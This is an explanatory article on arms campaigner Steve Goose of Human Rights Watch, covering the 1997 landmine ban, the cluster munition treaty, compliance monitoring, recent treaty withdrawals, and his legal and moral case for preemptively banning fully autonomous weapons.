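# Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch: from banning landmines to opposing killer robots

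## Steve Goose, Human Rights Watch and the 1997 landmine ban

Steve Goose is an arms campaigner who joined Human Rights Watch (HRW) in 1993. HRW is a New York organization that investigates human rights abuses and violations of the laws of war. Goose worked on the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel landmines and the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions. In 2012 he and HRW helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

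The landmine ban is relevant to the debate about AI because the same people went on to campaign against killer robots. Mary Wareham, who worked with Goose on the mine treaty, later coordinated the killer robots campaign. Jody Williams, the landmine campaign's first coordinator, wrote in a foreword for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2019), that the landmine model had shaped the newer campaign since before its launch in April 2013. States also discuss autonomous weapons in the same forum, the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, whose landmine talks produced so little in 1996 that Canada started a separate negotiation. HRW's Bonnie Docherty addressed the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons on 1 September 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

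Goose had earlier worked on the staff of the US Congress and done research for the Center for Defense Information. By the mid-1990s he was program director of HRW's arms unit, and he headed it as executive director from 2002 until April 2024. He also chaired the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) from 1997 to 2024. HRW has since merged the unit into a Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division, where his title was arms campaigns director according to Human Rights Watch (2024) and an undated staff profile, Human Rights Watch's *Stephen Goose*. It is unclear from public sources whether he still holds the post in late 2026. Verity Coyle, the division's deputy director for arms, oversees the work on landmines and killer robots, according to Human Rights Watch's *Verity Coyle*.

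### The legal case against the mine

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has two basic rules about attacks. The rule of distinction allows fighters to attack only military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids them to attack even a military target if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. As ordinarily applied, both rules assume that a person looks at the target and judges it around the time of the attack.

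Nobody chooses the victim of an antipersonnel mine. A soldier lays it and leaves, and it explodes under whoever steps on it, whether that is an enemy the same week or a farmer twenty years later. In a December 1997 text that appears in RFK Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non-violence*, Williams granted that a mine might be militarily justifiable on the day of a battle, or even for two months, but objected that it goes on killing after the peace.

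Soon after a round of talks failed in autumn 1995, Goose argued in *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines* that customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, already required a ban. He argued briefly that mines fail the test of distinction, because a weapon that acts after a delay cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and nobody can control its effects. Proportionality was harder to assess, because nobody can weigh a single mine's harm against its military use without knowing whom it will hit. Goose therefore assessed mines as a class, and judged that the injuries and long-term danger far outweighed the military use. The US State Department estimated at the time that mines killed or maimed 26,000 people a year, the vast majority of them civilians.

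Governments could reject that second step. Armies normally judge proportionality one attack at a time, and a state that fences its minefields or builds mines that deactivate themselves can accept the rule but deny that its own mines break it. The United States took roughly this position, proposing that all remotely delivered mines, such as those dropped from aircraft, destroy themselves after a set period and have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, to disable any that fail to do so.

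Goose replied that a flat ban is easier to follow, monitor and enforce than a patchwork of restrictions, and that it brings disgrace on anyone who keeps using the weapon. The talks gave some support to his first point. By his account, delegations began by discussing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the self-destruct mechanism and drifted towards 1 in 20.

### From a Cambodian survey to a joint call

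The campaign began before Goose's time. In March 1991 Eric Stover, then a consultant for HRW, recruited James Cobey, an orthopedic surgeon and epidemiologist, for a six-week trip to Cambodia. Rae McGrath, founder of the mine clearance charity Mines Advisory Group, went with them. Cobey recalls in Physicians for Human Rights' *Our Work Isn’t Finished Yet* that Stover wanted to collect testimony, while he himself wanted numbers. They reviewed about two years of surgical logbooks in government, charity and Red Cross hospitals, then used estimates of the country's population and number of hospitals to calculate that mines had injured one in every 236 Cambodians. This rough figure left out anyone who never reached a hospital.

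HRW and Physicians for Human Rights published the findings that year as *The Coward's War*. It contained the first call for a comprehensive ban, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *Nobel Peace Prize*. Williams says in an interview for the Canadian Museum for Human Rights' *Jody Williams and the campaign to ban landmines* that Bobby Muller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Thomas Gebauer of the aid group Medico International then approached her to lead a campaign. In October 1992 those two organizations met with HRW, Handicap International, the Mines Advisory Group and Physicians for Human Rights at HRW's New York office. The six jointly called for an end to the use, production, trade and stockpiling of antipersonnel mines, and for more money for clearance and for victims.

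Goose joined HRW the following year, after it had founded the campaign, although Harvard Gazette's *One win against weapons could fuel another* (2018) describes him as a co-founder. His first assignment was to draft *Landmines: A Deadly Legacy* (1993), a joint report with Physicians for Human Rights. HRW says the report became the reference book for the diplomats, officials and activists who worked on the ban.

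### The veto in the CCW

The CCW was the obvious place to ask for a ban. It took effect in 1983, and Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, calls it an umbrella treaty, to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Its Protocol II restricted mines without banning them. Members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal, and whatever they all accept will be close to what the most reluctant army wants.

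The treaty's member states met in Vienna from 25 September to 13 October 1995 to review it. They agreed on a new protocol against blinding lasers but deadlocked on mines. Sweden had put a ban into the conference president's working text, and eighteen nations had by then declared support for one, but delegations called it a non-starter and spent almost no time on it. China, India, Pakistan and Mexico rejected fact-finding missions as an intrusion on sovereignty. Goose reported that participants most often blamed China, Russia, India and Pakistan for the lack of agreement on technical limits. Most of the campaign groups did not lobby on those limits because doing so would have implied that some mines were acceptable.

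Two more sessions in Geneva produced an amended protocol on 3 May 1996. It required mines to be detectable, and those scattered outside marked fields to destroy themselves after 30 days, but only from nine years after it took effect. States could still produce, export and use long-lived mines. Nearly half of the 51 states at the final session had supported a total ban, according to the Red Cross account, *Third Session of the Review Conference of States Parties* (1996).

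Religion News Service (1996) reported that the head of the US delegation, Michael Matheson, praised the result as "an important first step", while Eric Roethlisberger, vice president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), considered it "woefully inadequate". In *Statement on the Mine Ban Treaty*, Goose (2007) told the protocol's members that it was "largely irrelevant" and, where it was relevant, "largely inadequate". But he said in the same speech that the CCW as a whole could be an important humanitarian instrument.

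### Canada's separate negotiation

Campaigners and pro-ban governments were already developing a way around the veto in meetings in Geneva that spring. Williams (1999) writes in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that the first meetings felt tentative and that some campaigners worried the governments would hijack the effort to undermine a ban. On the day the CCW conference closed, Canada offered to host a meeting of pro-ban states in October.

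Fifty governments came to Ottawa as full participants and 24 as observers. They had prepared a declaration and a plan of action. In his closing remarks, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, challenged them to negotiate a treaty and return within a year or so to sign it. He said Canada would sign even if only one other country did. The campaigners cheered, but the governments sat silent. Williams recalls that even those that sincerely wanted a ban were "horrified", because Axworthy had stepped outside normal diplomatic procedure. They went along anyway. Austria wrote the draft, and meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels prepared for a final conference in Oslo in September 1997.

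Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counted 90 states as full participants in Oslo and 32 as observers. China, Russia and India, key figures in Vienna two years earlier, did not take part in the negotiation. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote, but the possibility of one meant that no single state could block the text.

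This mattered most for the United States. It wanted to keep antipersonnel mines in Korea, to keep an air-dropped pack that mixed them with anti-tank mines, and to have the right to leave the treaty if attacked. A long deferral would have met some of the same aims. President Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, defended the demands as part of a duty to keep American soldiers safe. Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of them, but the African states would not. Those states made up about a third of the participants, included some of the worst-mined countries in the world, and had enough votes to deny the United States a two-thirds majority. The United States withdrew to avoid losing a vote, and the conference adopted the text on 18 September.

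Velin reported that delegates in Oslo did not think a softer text would have brought in more of the big military powers, since China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future. But the strong text left the largest arsenals outside the ban. At a Washington event hosted by de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (*International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, 2000), Goose put the stockpiles at 110 million mines for China, 60 to 70 million for Russia and 11 million for the United States.

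### What the treaty requires

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The treaty covers any mine that its makers designed to go off through the contact or proximity of a person. The CCW protocol had said "primarily designed", a looser phrase that the Oslo negotiators left out. The other main terms are these:

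- Each state must destroy its stockpile within four years of the treaty taking effect for it. It may keep some mines for training in detection and clearance. The campaign wanted a fixed ceiling on that number and did not get one.
- Each state must clear its mined land within ten years, with extensions of up to ten years if a majority of members agrees.
- States "in a position to do so" must help with clearance and with the care of victims.
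- States report on themselves every year. If doubts arise about one of them, the members can send a fact-finding mission by majority vote.
- No state may attach reservations. A state may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months run out, it stays bound until the war ends.

The last provision is nearly the reverse of what the United States had asked for. The preamble also went against the United States, which, like Britain, did not want wording that implied mines are indiscriminate by nature rather than merely dangerous when used carelessly. The final text bases the ban partly on the principle of distinction, which is close to the argument Goose had published the year before.

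The campaign regretted that the treaty still allowed anti-tank mines with devices that explode when someone tampers with them. The treaty's verification is also weaker than that of traditional arms control agreements, so the campaign tried to fill the gap with its own yearly report, the *Landmine Monitor*.

Goose watched 122 states sign the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it took effect on 1 March 1999. Mines still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

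### The Nobel Prize and the division of credit

The Norwegian Nobel Committee announced on 10 October 1997 that the Peace Prize would go jointly to the ICBL and Jody Williams. Goose is not a laureate. HRW shared in the award as a founding member of the coalition, which by then had over 1,000 member groups, and McGrath received the prize on the campaign's behalf at the ceremony on 10 December, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *ICBL and Jody Williams Receive Nobel Peace Prize* (1997) records. Crawshaw's *Nobel prize is a triumph for the landmine 'good kids'* (1997) reported a complaint from the Halo Trust, which clears mines, that the campaign had given Westerners the idea that something was happening when there was only "talk and paperwork".

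HRW describes Goose's role in the treaty talks as central. HRW is his employer, but other evidence is consistent with its description. A photograph from Oslo shows him with Williams and Wareham, who then worked for the ICBL, preparing responses to the draft treaty. According to the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, the author notes to *Banning Landmines*, a book by Williams, Goose and Wareham, list him as head of the ICBL's delegation to the treaty's meetings since 1998. He also spoke for the campaign at the Nobel Centennial Symposia in Oslo on 7 December 2001, which the Nobel Prize site lists under *International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (2001).

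Others did much of the rest. Williams built and coordinated the coalition. The ICRC came out for a ban in 1994, and Belgium passed the first national one in March 1995. Axworthy took the diplomatic risk. Diana, Princess of Wales, put the issue on front pages around the world when she walked through an Angolan minefield in January 1997. In *Statement of Joost Hiltermann of Human Rights Watch regarding Nobel Peace Prize*, Hiltermann (1997) thanked a core group of six governments: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Norway, South Africa and Mexico. Mexico had helped to block verification in Vienna.

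ACCORD's *To Walk Without Fear* notes that in the 1998 collection of the same name, Williams and Goose describe how a coalition of non-governmental organizations led the world towards the ban, while Canadian diplomats give their own account of the bargaining. Goose told a Harvard audience in 2018 that civil society drove the process, but also credited governments, saying that campaigners and a core group of governments "spoke every day, conspiring to make the ban on landmines come about". He recalled that everybody had said a ban was impossible, and that once it was done people called it a one-off.

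## Humanitarian disarmament: the method, the cluster munition ban and the limits of stigma

In 2008 many of the campaigners and governments behind the landmine ban repeated their success with a treaty on cluster munitions. Their approach is known as humanitarian disarmament. In a 2017 Human Rights Watch article, *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots*, Goose described it as putting "top priority on the welfare of civilians" by creating strong international standards, with non-governmental organizations playing a prominent role. He dated the idea to the 1997 Nobel Prize.

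Traditional arms control starts from the balance of forces between rivals. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each. Its purpose was to keep either side from gaining enough of an advantage to attack, so neither would have accepted the limit alone. Under a humanitarian ban, a state gives up a weapon because of the harm it does to civilians, whatever the state's neighbours do. The treaty can therefore start without the powers that own most of the weapons, but a member that borders one of those powers loses a military capability that its neighbour keeps.

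### The parts of the method

The landmine campaign had six main parts, and campaigners used them again for cluster munitions:

- Researchers gather evidence of civilian harm in the field, as the surgeons' logbooks provided in Cambodia. Generals can claim to know best what a weapon is worth in battle, but doctors and clearance workers know more about what it does afterwards.
- A coalition makes one simple demand. Groups with quite different interests can then campaign together, and a government cannot easily satisfy them with a partial measure.
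- Campaigners work with small and medium-sized states. Those governments can write drafts, host conferences and vote, none of which a campaign group can do.
- If one state can block the existing forum, the willing governments negotiate somewhere else.
- The treaty bans the weapon completely. Goose argued in the 2017 article that this leaves no room for different interpretations, whereas under mere regulation governments could still obtain the weapon and would be tempted to use it illegally.
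- Campaigners monitor compliance themselves. This supports the stigma attached to the weapon, since nobody can shame a government for conduct that nobody knows about.

### The Convention on Cluster Munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters submunitions, or bomblets, over a wide area. In a town they hit whoever is there. Many fail to explode and lie on the ground like landmines until someone finds or disturbs them. In 2003 HRW helped found the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigned for a ban, according to HRW's *Cluster Munitions* (2026).

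Israel's bombardment of southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets among homes and fields. That November, CCW members met to review the treaty, and some proposed negotiations on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China were among those opposed, and because the CCW decides by consensus, the meeting agreed only to further expert discussions. Norway then announced that it would start a separate process, as Canada had done ten years earlier.

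In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments committed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase left room for argument, and several European governments wanted to exempt models with self-destruct devices or low failure rates. But clearance teams in Lebanon had found many unexploded bomblets of a type fitted with self-destruct devices, which made manufacturers' figures harder to trust. After meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008. The treaty opened for signature that December and took effect on 1 August 2010.

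The treaty covers any conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. A weapon falls outside the definition if it meets five conditions together:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if the mechanism fails.

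A few artillery shells fall outside the treaty's definition of a cluster munition, including the German SMArt 155, whose two submunitions scan the ground for vehicles. The ban is complete for the weapons it covers, but the negotiators settled part of the dispute over exceptions through that definition. It excludes these shells partly because their sensors find their own targets, which is an awkward precedent for the later campaign against autonomous weapons.

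Members must destroy their stockpiles within eight years and clear their land within ten, as ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) sets out. They must also help victims and their families. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns merged to form ICBL-CMC. Campaigners worried about a concession that still lets members take part in military operations alongside states that have not joined and might use the weapon.

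### The weaker protocol of 2011

The CCW talks continued after the new treaty took effect. By the November 2011 review conference, the United States was backing a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones that met technical conditions, such as a failure rate of no more than one percent or a single safeguard. They would have had up to twelve years to stop using some of the others.

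Supporters made a serious case that a modest rule binding the states outside the Oslo process, which held most of the world's cluster munitions, might remove more weapons than a strict rule those states ignored. The campaigners answered that the protocol would give legal cover to weapons that more than a hundred states had just agreed to ban. They also warned that governments would for the first time be adopting a humanitarian rule weaker than one already in force. Goose, who in the 2017 article described the CCW's usual approach as "go slow and aim low", lobbied against the draft with the coalition. About fifty states declared they could not accept it, and the conference ended on 25 November without a protocol.

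It is hard to say who was right. The protocol might have kept some older stock out of the war in Ukraine, but armies could have kept firing newer munitions and cited the protocol as permission.

### How the Landmine Monitor checks compliance

Goose created the Landmine Monitor so that campaigners could compare governments' own declarations with other evidence. It covers the use, production, trade and stockpiling of mines, along with casualties, clearance and funding. The 27th edition, *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025), lists HRW as one of five member organizations on the committee responsible for it. A sister report on cluster munitions followed in 2010, with Goose as its final editor, according to Common Dreams (2010).

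Self-reporting leaves large gaps. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest cluster munition report, notes that only about half the members file their yearly updates regularly, and five have never filed a first report. The Monitor's researchers therefore also use official documents, press reports and battlefield images, and try to distinguish confirmed from unconfirmed claims. In the 2026 edition they added Ukraine to the list of cluster munition producers after reviewing evidence of a 2019 missile test. They could not confirm press reports that Greece planned to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, or establish who used the weapon in Mali in May 2026.

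In December 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that photos and videos on social media increasingly indicated new use of antipersonnel mines by Ukrainian forces, though the scale was unclear. A year later, the Monitor's researchers went further and found that Ukraine had been using the mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

The Monitor's researchers cannot demand entry to a depot, and the organizations behind them want the ban to succeed, but they also publish figures unfavorable to their own side. The 2025 edition recorded 6,279 casualties in 2024, including 1,945 deaths, and 90 percent of the casualties were civilians. The 2026 edition recorded 6,929 casualties in 2025, 84 percent of them civilians. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) calculates the rise in casualties at 10 percent. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding*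 (2026) breaks the 2025 total down into at least 1,955 people killed and 4,930 injured, which leaves a few dozen whose fate is unknown.

These figures count people recorded as killed or injured by any kind of mine, leftover cluster bomblets or other unexploded ordnance, so they can rise without any army laying more mines. Syria's casualties grew by more than half to 1,602 in 2025, largely because people were returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Myanmar had the most, 1,891, and both the army and its opponents are still laying mines there. The US State Department estimated that there were 26,000 victims a year in the mid-1990s. That estimate covered all victims, while the Monitor counts only recorded ones, so comparing the two may exaggerate how much safer the world has become.

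### Does stigma restrain states outside the treaties?

Stigma is meant to work through public condemnation, making even governments that never joined a treaty reluctant to use, sell or make the weapon. Members of the cluster munition treaty must help bring this about. A working paper of July 2026 from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) commits them to discourage use by states outside the treaty "in every possible way". At the review conference in Laos that September, members condemned any use by anyone, a Cambodian official told Agence Kampuchea Presse (*Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use*, 2026).

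The treaty has 112 full members, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it. Nobody has confirmed any use of cluster munitions by a member since 2008. According to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026), 42 members have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. This record is good evidence that the treaty works for states that join. But members accepted a legal duty, and many of them had little need of the weapon in the first place, so their record is only weak evidence that stigma restrains anyone else.

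The fall in production is open to the same objection. Eighteen countries have stopped making cluster munitions, but UN News (2025) reported that all of them except Argentina have now joined the treaty. Trade has shrunk too. At least 15 countries once supplied more than 50 types of cluster munitions to at least 60 others. No member is known to have made a forbidden transfer since the treaty took effect, but this is again evidence only about members.

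Some evidence of stigma comes from states outside the treaty. Only ten countries used cluster munitions in the treaty's first 15 years. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 non-members, voted for the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) cites protests by Israel and Cambodia, both non-members, over the alleged use of cluster munitions against them. These protests are weaker evidence, since a government under attack has reason to condemn any weapon used against it.

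Israel has since become a counterexample. It announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. The Monitor's 2025 edition reported signs of new production in four countries, and the 2026 edition reported them in nine: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Part of that increase may reflect better evidence. Even so, none of the nine is a member of the convention, and non-members are the states that stigma was supposed to influence.

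Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. These weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 946 of them in attacks and 117 by remnants. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) ranks this total as the second highest for any year since the Monitor began recording. Ukraine accounted for 927 of the casualties.

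US conduct is also a problem for the theory, because the United States is a democracy and many of its closest allies belong to the treaty. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* counts at least seven US transfers to Ukraine announced between July 2023 and October 2024. In December 2025 the United States voted against the UN resolution for the first time, joined only by Russia. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 US-made cluster munitions from Türkiye, partly through a private company in Bulgaria, which belongs to the treaty.

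The evidence suggests that stigma can restrain states that have other options and little immediate need for the weapon, but it has done much less to restrain states at war or their suppliers.

### Leaving the treaties

Between 2024 and 2026 the problem spread from non-members to members. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and on 6 March 2025 became the first state to leave the cluster munition treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes six months, and the last one took effect in February 2026. The treaty had 166 members in December 2025 and now has 162, because five states left and Lebanon joined.

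The five states cite the security situation in their region and a growing military threat from Russia, which is outside the treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine. Minefields are cheap, and they slow and channel an attacker's forces, which is especially useful to a small army with a long border. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reported that military analysts had made a similar case for Ukraine, arguing that leaving the treaty could help it slow Russian advances. This is essentially an arms control argument that a state should not give up a useful weapon if its likely enemy keeps it.

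Campaigners reply that antipersonnel mines kill indiscriminately, and that mined land drives people from their homes, stops farming and blocks aid long afterwards. They also fear the precedent. Mark Hiznay of HRW, an editor of the 2025 Monitor, called for governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning the withdrawals, partly to preserve respect for the laws of war generally. At least 22 members, the ICRC, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed deep concern. The campaigners' stronger point is that the five states would mostly be mining their own land, and their own citizens would have to live with the results, though none of this shows that mines would fail to delay an invasion.

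None of the five appears in the 2026 Monitor's findings on new mine use, as reported by ABC News. They have regained the right to lay antipersonnel mines, but it is not yet clear how they will use it.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty continues to bind a state that withdraws while at war. Withdrawal would not have freed it to use mines against Russia. On 21 July 2025 it instead announced that it would suspend its obligations for the duration of the war. The treaty has no provision for this, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) describes the step as unlawful. Several states have submitted objections to the UN. If other members came to accept such suspensions, a state could keep the ban in peacetime and drop it during a war, when its negotiators had meant it to apply.

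## Goose's case for banning fully autonomous weapons before they are used

Autonomous weapons had no known victims yet, so Goose could not open his case against them with evidence such as surgeons' logbooks. He had to argue from what the weapons would probably do. Goose (2015) made this argument to AI researchers in Austin, Texas, that January in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*. In December he repeated most of it in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, which printed a reply by the roboticist Ronald Arkin alongside it.

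### What counts as a fully autonomous weapon

Goose's definition, a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human involvement once activated, closely matched the wording of a 2012 Pentagon directive. In his 2017 article for Human Rights Watch, Goose discussed several weapons that armies already had or were developing:

| Weapon | What people do | What the machine does | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
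| Armed drone, such as the MQ-9 Reaper | Decide whether to fire | Takes off, lands and flies to set points | Human-controlled |
| South Korean SGR-1 sentry gun | Judge the threat and decide whether to fire | Detects movement and alerts a command centre | Human-supervised |
| Dutch Goalkeeper and Patriot defences | Choose how automatically the system runs, and monitor it | Responds to incoming threats | Automatic |
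| US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile | Select a target at the start | Flies hundreds of miles out of contact, then identifies and attacks a ship | Semi-autonomous, according to the Pentagon |
| Landmine | Lay it | Explodes when something triggers it | Automatic |

The drone is easy to classify. The sentry gun falls outside the definition only because of how armies currently set it up. One of its developers said that the original version could fire automatically, and that customers asked for safeguards because they feared mistakes. Changing the gun's settings could therefore bring it under the ban. The missile is harder to classify because a person selects the target at the start, but nobody later confirms that the missile has found the right ship.

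Read literally, the definition also covers a Patriot battery in automatic mode. In their 2013 essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman count the Patriot among existing autonomous weapons. In his article, Goose excludes such defences by distinguishing automatic weapons, which follow fixed commands in a structured setting, from autonomous ones, which have more freedom to determine their own actions in an open setting. These defences also fire at munitions, not people.

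The article also classes landmines as automatic, because they react in one simple and predictable way. But nobody intervenes between the time a mine is laid and the time it explodes, and Goose had spent the 1990s condemning mines partly for that reason. If the only wrong were the absence of a person at the moment of attack, mines would be as bad as robots. The classification makes sense only if it also matters that a robot would select its victims in ways nobody could fully predict.

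Anderson and Waxman doubt that a treaty could draw this line. They describe a robot scout that at first only points out threats to a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. In a later version, the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. In a still later version, it fires on its own and asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. The human role shrinks at each step, and no single step clearly makes the weapon autonomous.

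Goose told the Austin audience that treaty negotiators settle definitions last. That fairly describes the mine and cluster munition talks, but those negotiators were arguing about objects they could take apart and inspect. Autonomy is harder to define because it may depend on how much time and information an operator has.

### What the ban would leave alone

Goose did not oppose AI, military robots or greater autonomy in weapons, which he thought could bring military and humanitarian benefits. In an earlier article, *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014), he named precursors such as the American X-47B and British Taranis aircraft, and explained that the campaign was not targeting them. It wanted governments to examine how such systems keep people in control.

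Goose would have banned research only if the technology had no use except in fully autonomous weapons, or if its developers explicitly intended it for them. Hardly any software meets the first condition, since a program that recognizes vehicles can guide a delivery van or a missile, and the second depends on what developers admit. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which Goose co-edited, accepts that the ban on development might be narrow. The ban would still stop member states from signing contracts for such weapons.

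### Whether a machine may decide who dies

Goose considered the moral objection perhaps the most powerful. Machines lack the compassion that often stops people from killing, and many people regard a death decided by a machine as an attack on human dignity. The 2016 report adds that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes and cannot be morally at fault for taking it. Better sensors would not change this, so the objection could justify a permanent ban even if machines became very accurate.

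Moshe Vardi, the magazine's editor-in-chief, called Goose's moral line "fundamentally vague" in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an editorial in the same issue as the exchange with Arkin. He argued that even now people do not make every life-and-death decision in war. A strike results from many choices, some made by people and some by machines, and it is nearly impossible to say which of them caused the death. His example was *The Terminator*, in which a defence network selects the victim and sends the robot to kill her. By the usual definition the robot is not autonomous, because the network chose its target.

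This is a good objection to the wording, but a blurred line can still have clear cases on either side. A machine that searches a town for people to kill, with nobody reviewing its choices, is plainly different from a rifle. HRW tried to make the line more exact in 2016 by requiring human control over each attack. That rules out designing a weapon, deciding where to send it and leaving the rest to the machine.

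Anderson and Waxman reject the principle itself. They expect people to trust driverless cars and surgical robots with their lives once these prove safer than humans, and to judge weapons in the same way. They care about how reliably a weapon complies with the law, and consider it incidental whether a person or a machine pulls the trigger. The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, because killing someone is a failure for a car but may be what a weapon was meant to do. But they are right that the argument ultimately rests on a principle that people either accept or do not.

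### The Martens Clause and the polls

Goose used the Martens Clause, from the Hague Convention of 1899, to turn the moral objection into a legal one. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and fighters under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers think a weapon can be unlawful just because it offends humanity or public conscience. Others use the two ideas only to interpret existing rules, and critics of the ban think the clause matters only in the rare cases that existing law doesn't cover. Goose argued that fully autonomous weapons would probably fail the clause's test because most people react to them with visceral disgust.

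He also told the AI researchers that a University of Massachusetts poll had found two-thirds of Americans "aware of the issue" opposed. The political scientist Charli Carpenter published the full results in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013). In May 2013, YouGov told 1,000 Americans that several nations were developing robots that could make targeting and firing decisions alone, then asked how they felt about "the trend toward using completely autonomous" weapons in war. Of those asked, 55 percent were opposed, 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were not sure. Goose's two-thirds leaves out those who were not sure, and the question did not measure awareness. The 2016 HRW report gives the figure correctly, as 68 percent of those with a view.

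The poll was otherwise careful. Half the respondents read about "lethal robots" instead of "robotic weapons", and Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. She noted in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) that active-duty troops were the most opposed, and HRW puts their opposition at 73 percent.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, repeated a version of the question and found 48 percent opposed and 38 percent in favour. Opposition weakened when he told people that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives, and he concluded that it was too early to invoke the Martens Clause. Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had given people reasons to support the weapons but none to oppose them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions.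 She also distinguished conscience from opinion. In the written answers to her own poll, supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

Later polls partly support Goose's position. Ipsos reported in January 2019 that 61 percent of 18,795 respondents opposed fully autonomous weapons and 22 percent supported them, though in India 50 percent supported them and 37 percent were opposed. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) compared six military uses of AI in a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but respondents did not reject military AI as a whole, a distinction close to the one Goose made.

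It is less clear that people object on principle. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes depend significantly on whether people think the weapons make more errors than human-operated ones. If much of the opposition would fade if the weapons made fewer errors, it reflects worry about mistakes more than a conviction that machines must never kill.

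### Could a machine obey the laws of war?

Goose's second premise was that machines might never be able to apply the rules of distinction and proportionality. Telling a fighter from a civilian often means judging intent, such as whether a man with a rifle is about to surrender. Proportionality is harder because a small change in the facts can change the answer. The US Air Force has called proportionality "an inherently subjective determination". The 2016 report notes that lawyers ask whether a reasonable commander would have launched the attack. It argues that this judgment has to fit the conditions at the moment of the strike, and cannot be made in advance by whoever programmed or deployed the weapon.

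Anderson and Waxman accept that engineers were a long way from programming such judgments for a crowded city, but they say the first lawful systems would not need to make them. Designers could prevent a weapon from firing if it detects any human within a set distance of the target, or build it only for places with few civilians, such as the deep sea. This is a strong reply to the claim that no autonomous weapon could be lawful, but it does not justify a weapon that seeks out and attacks people in a town.

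Arkin went further, arguing in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, that machines might eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, because soldiers' own record is so poor. People have slaughtered civilians in wars for millennia, and modern combat puts them under stresses that no human can handle well. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It does not get angry or frightened. It can also avoid scenario fulfillment, the habit of fitting new information to the story one already expects, which contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working beside soldiers could also report the soldiers' violations.

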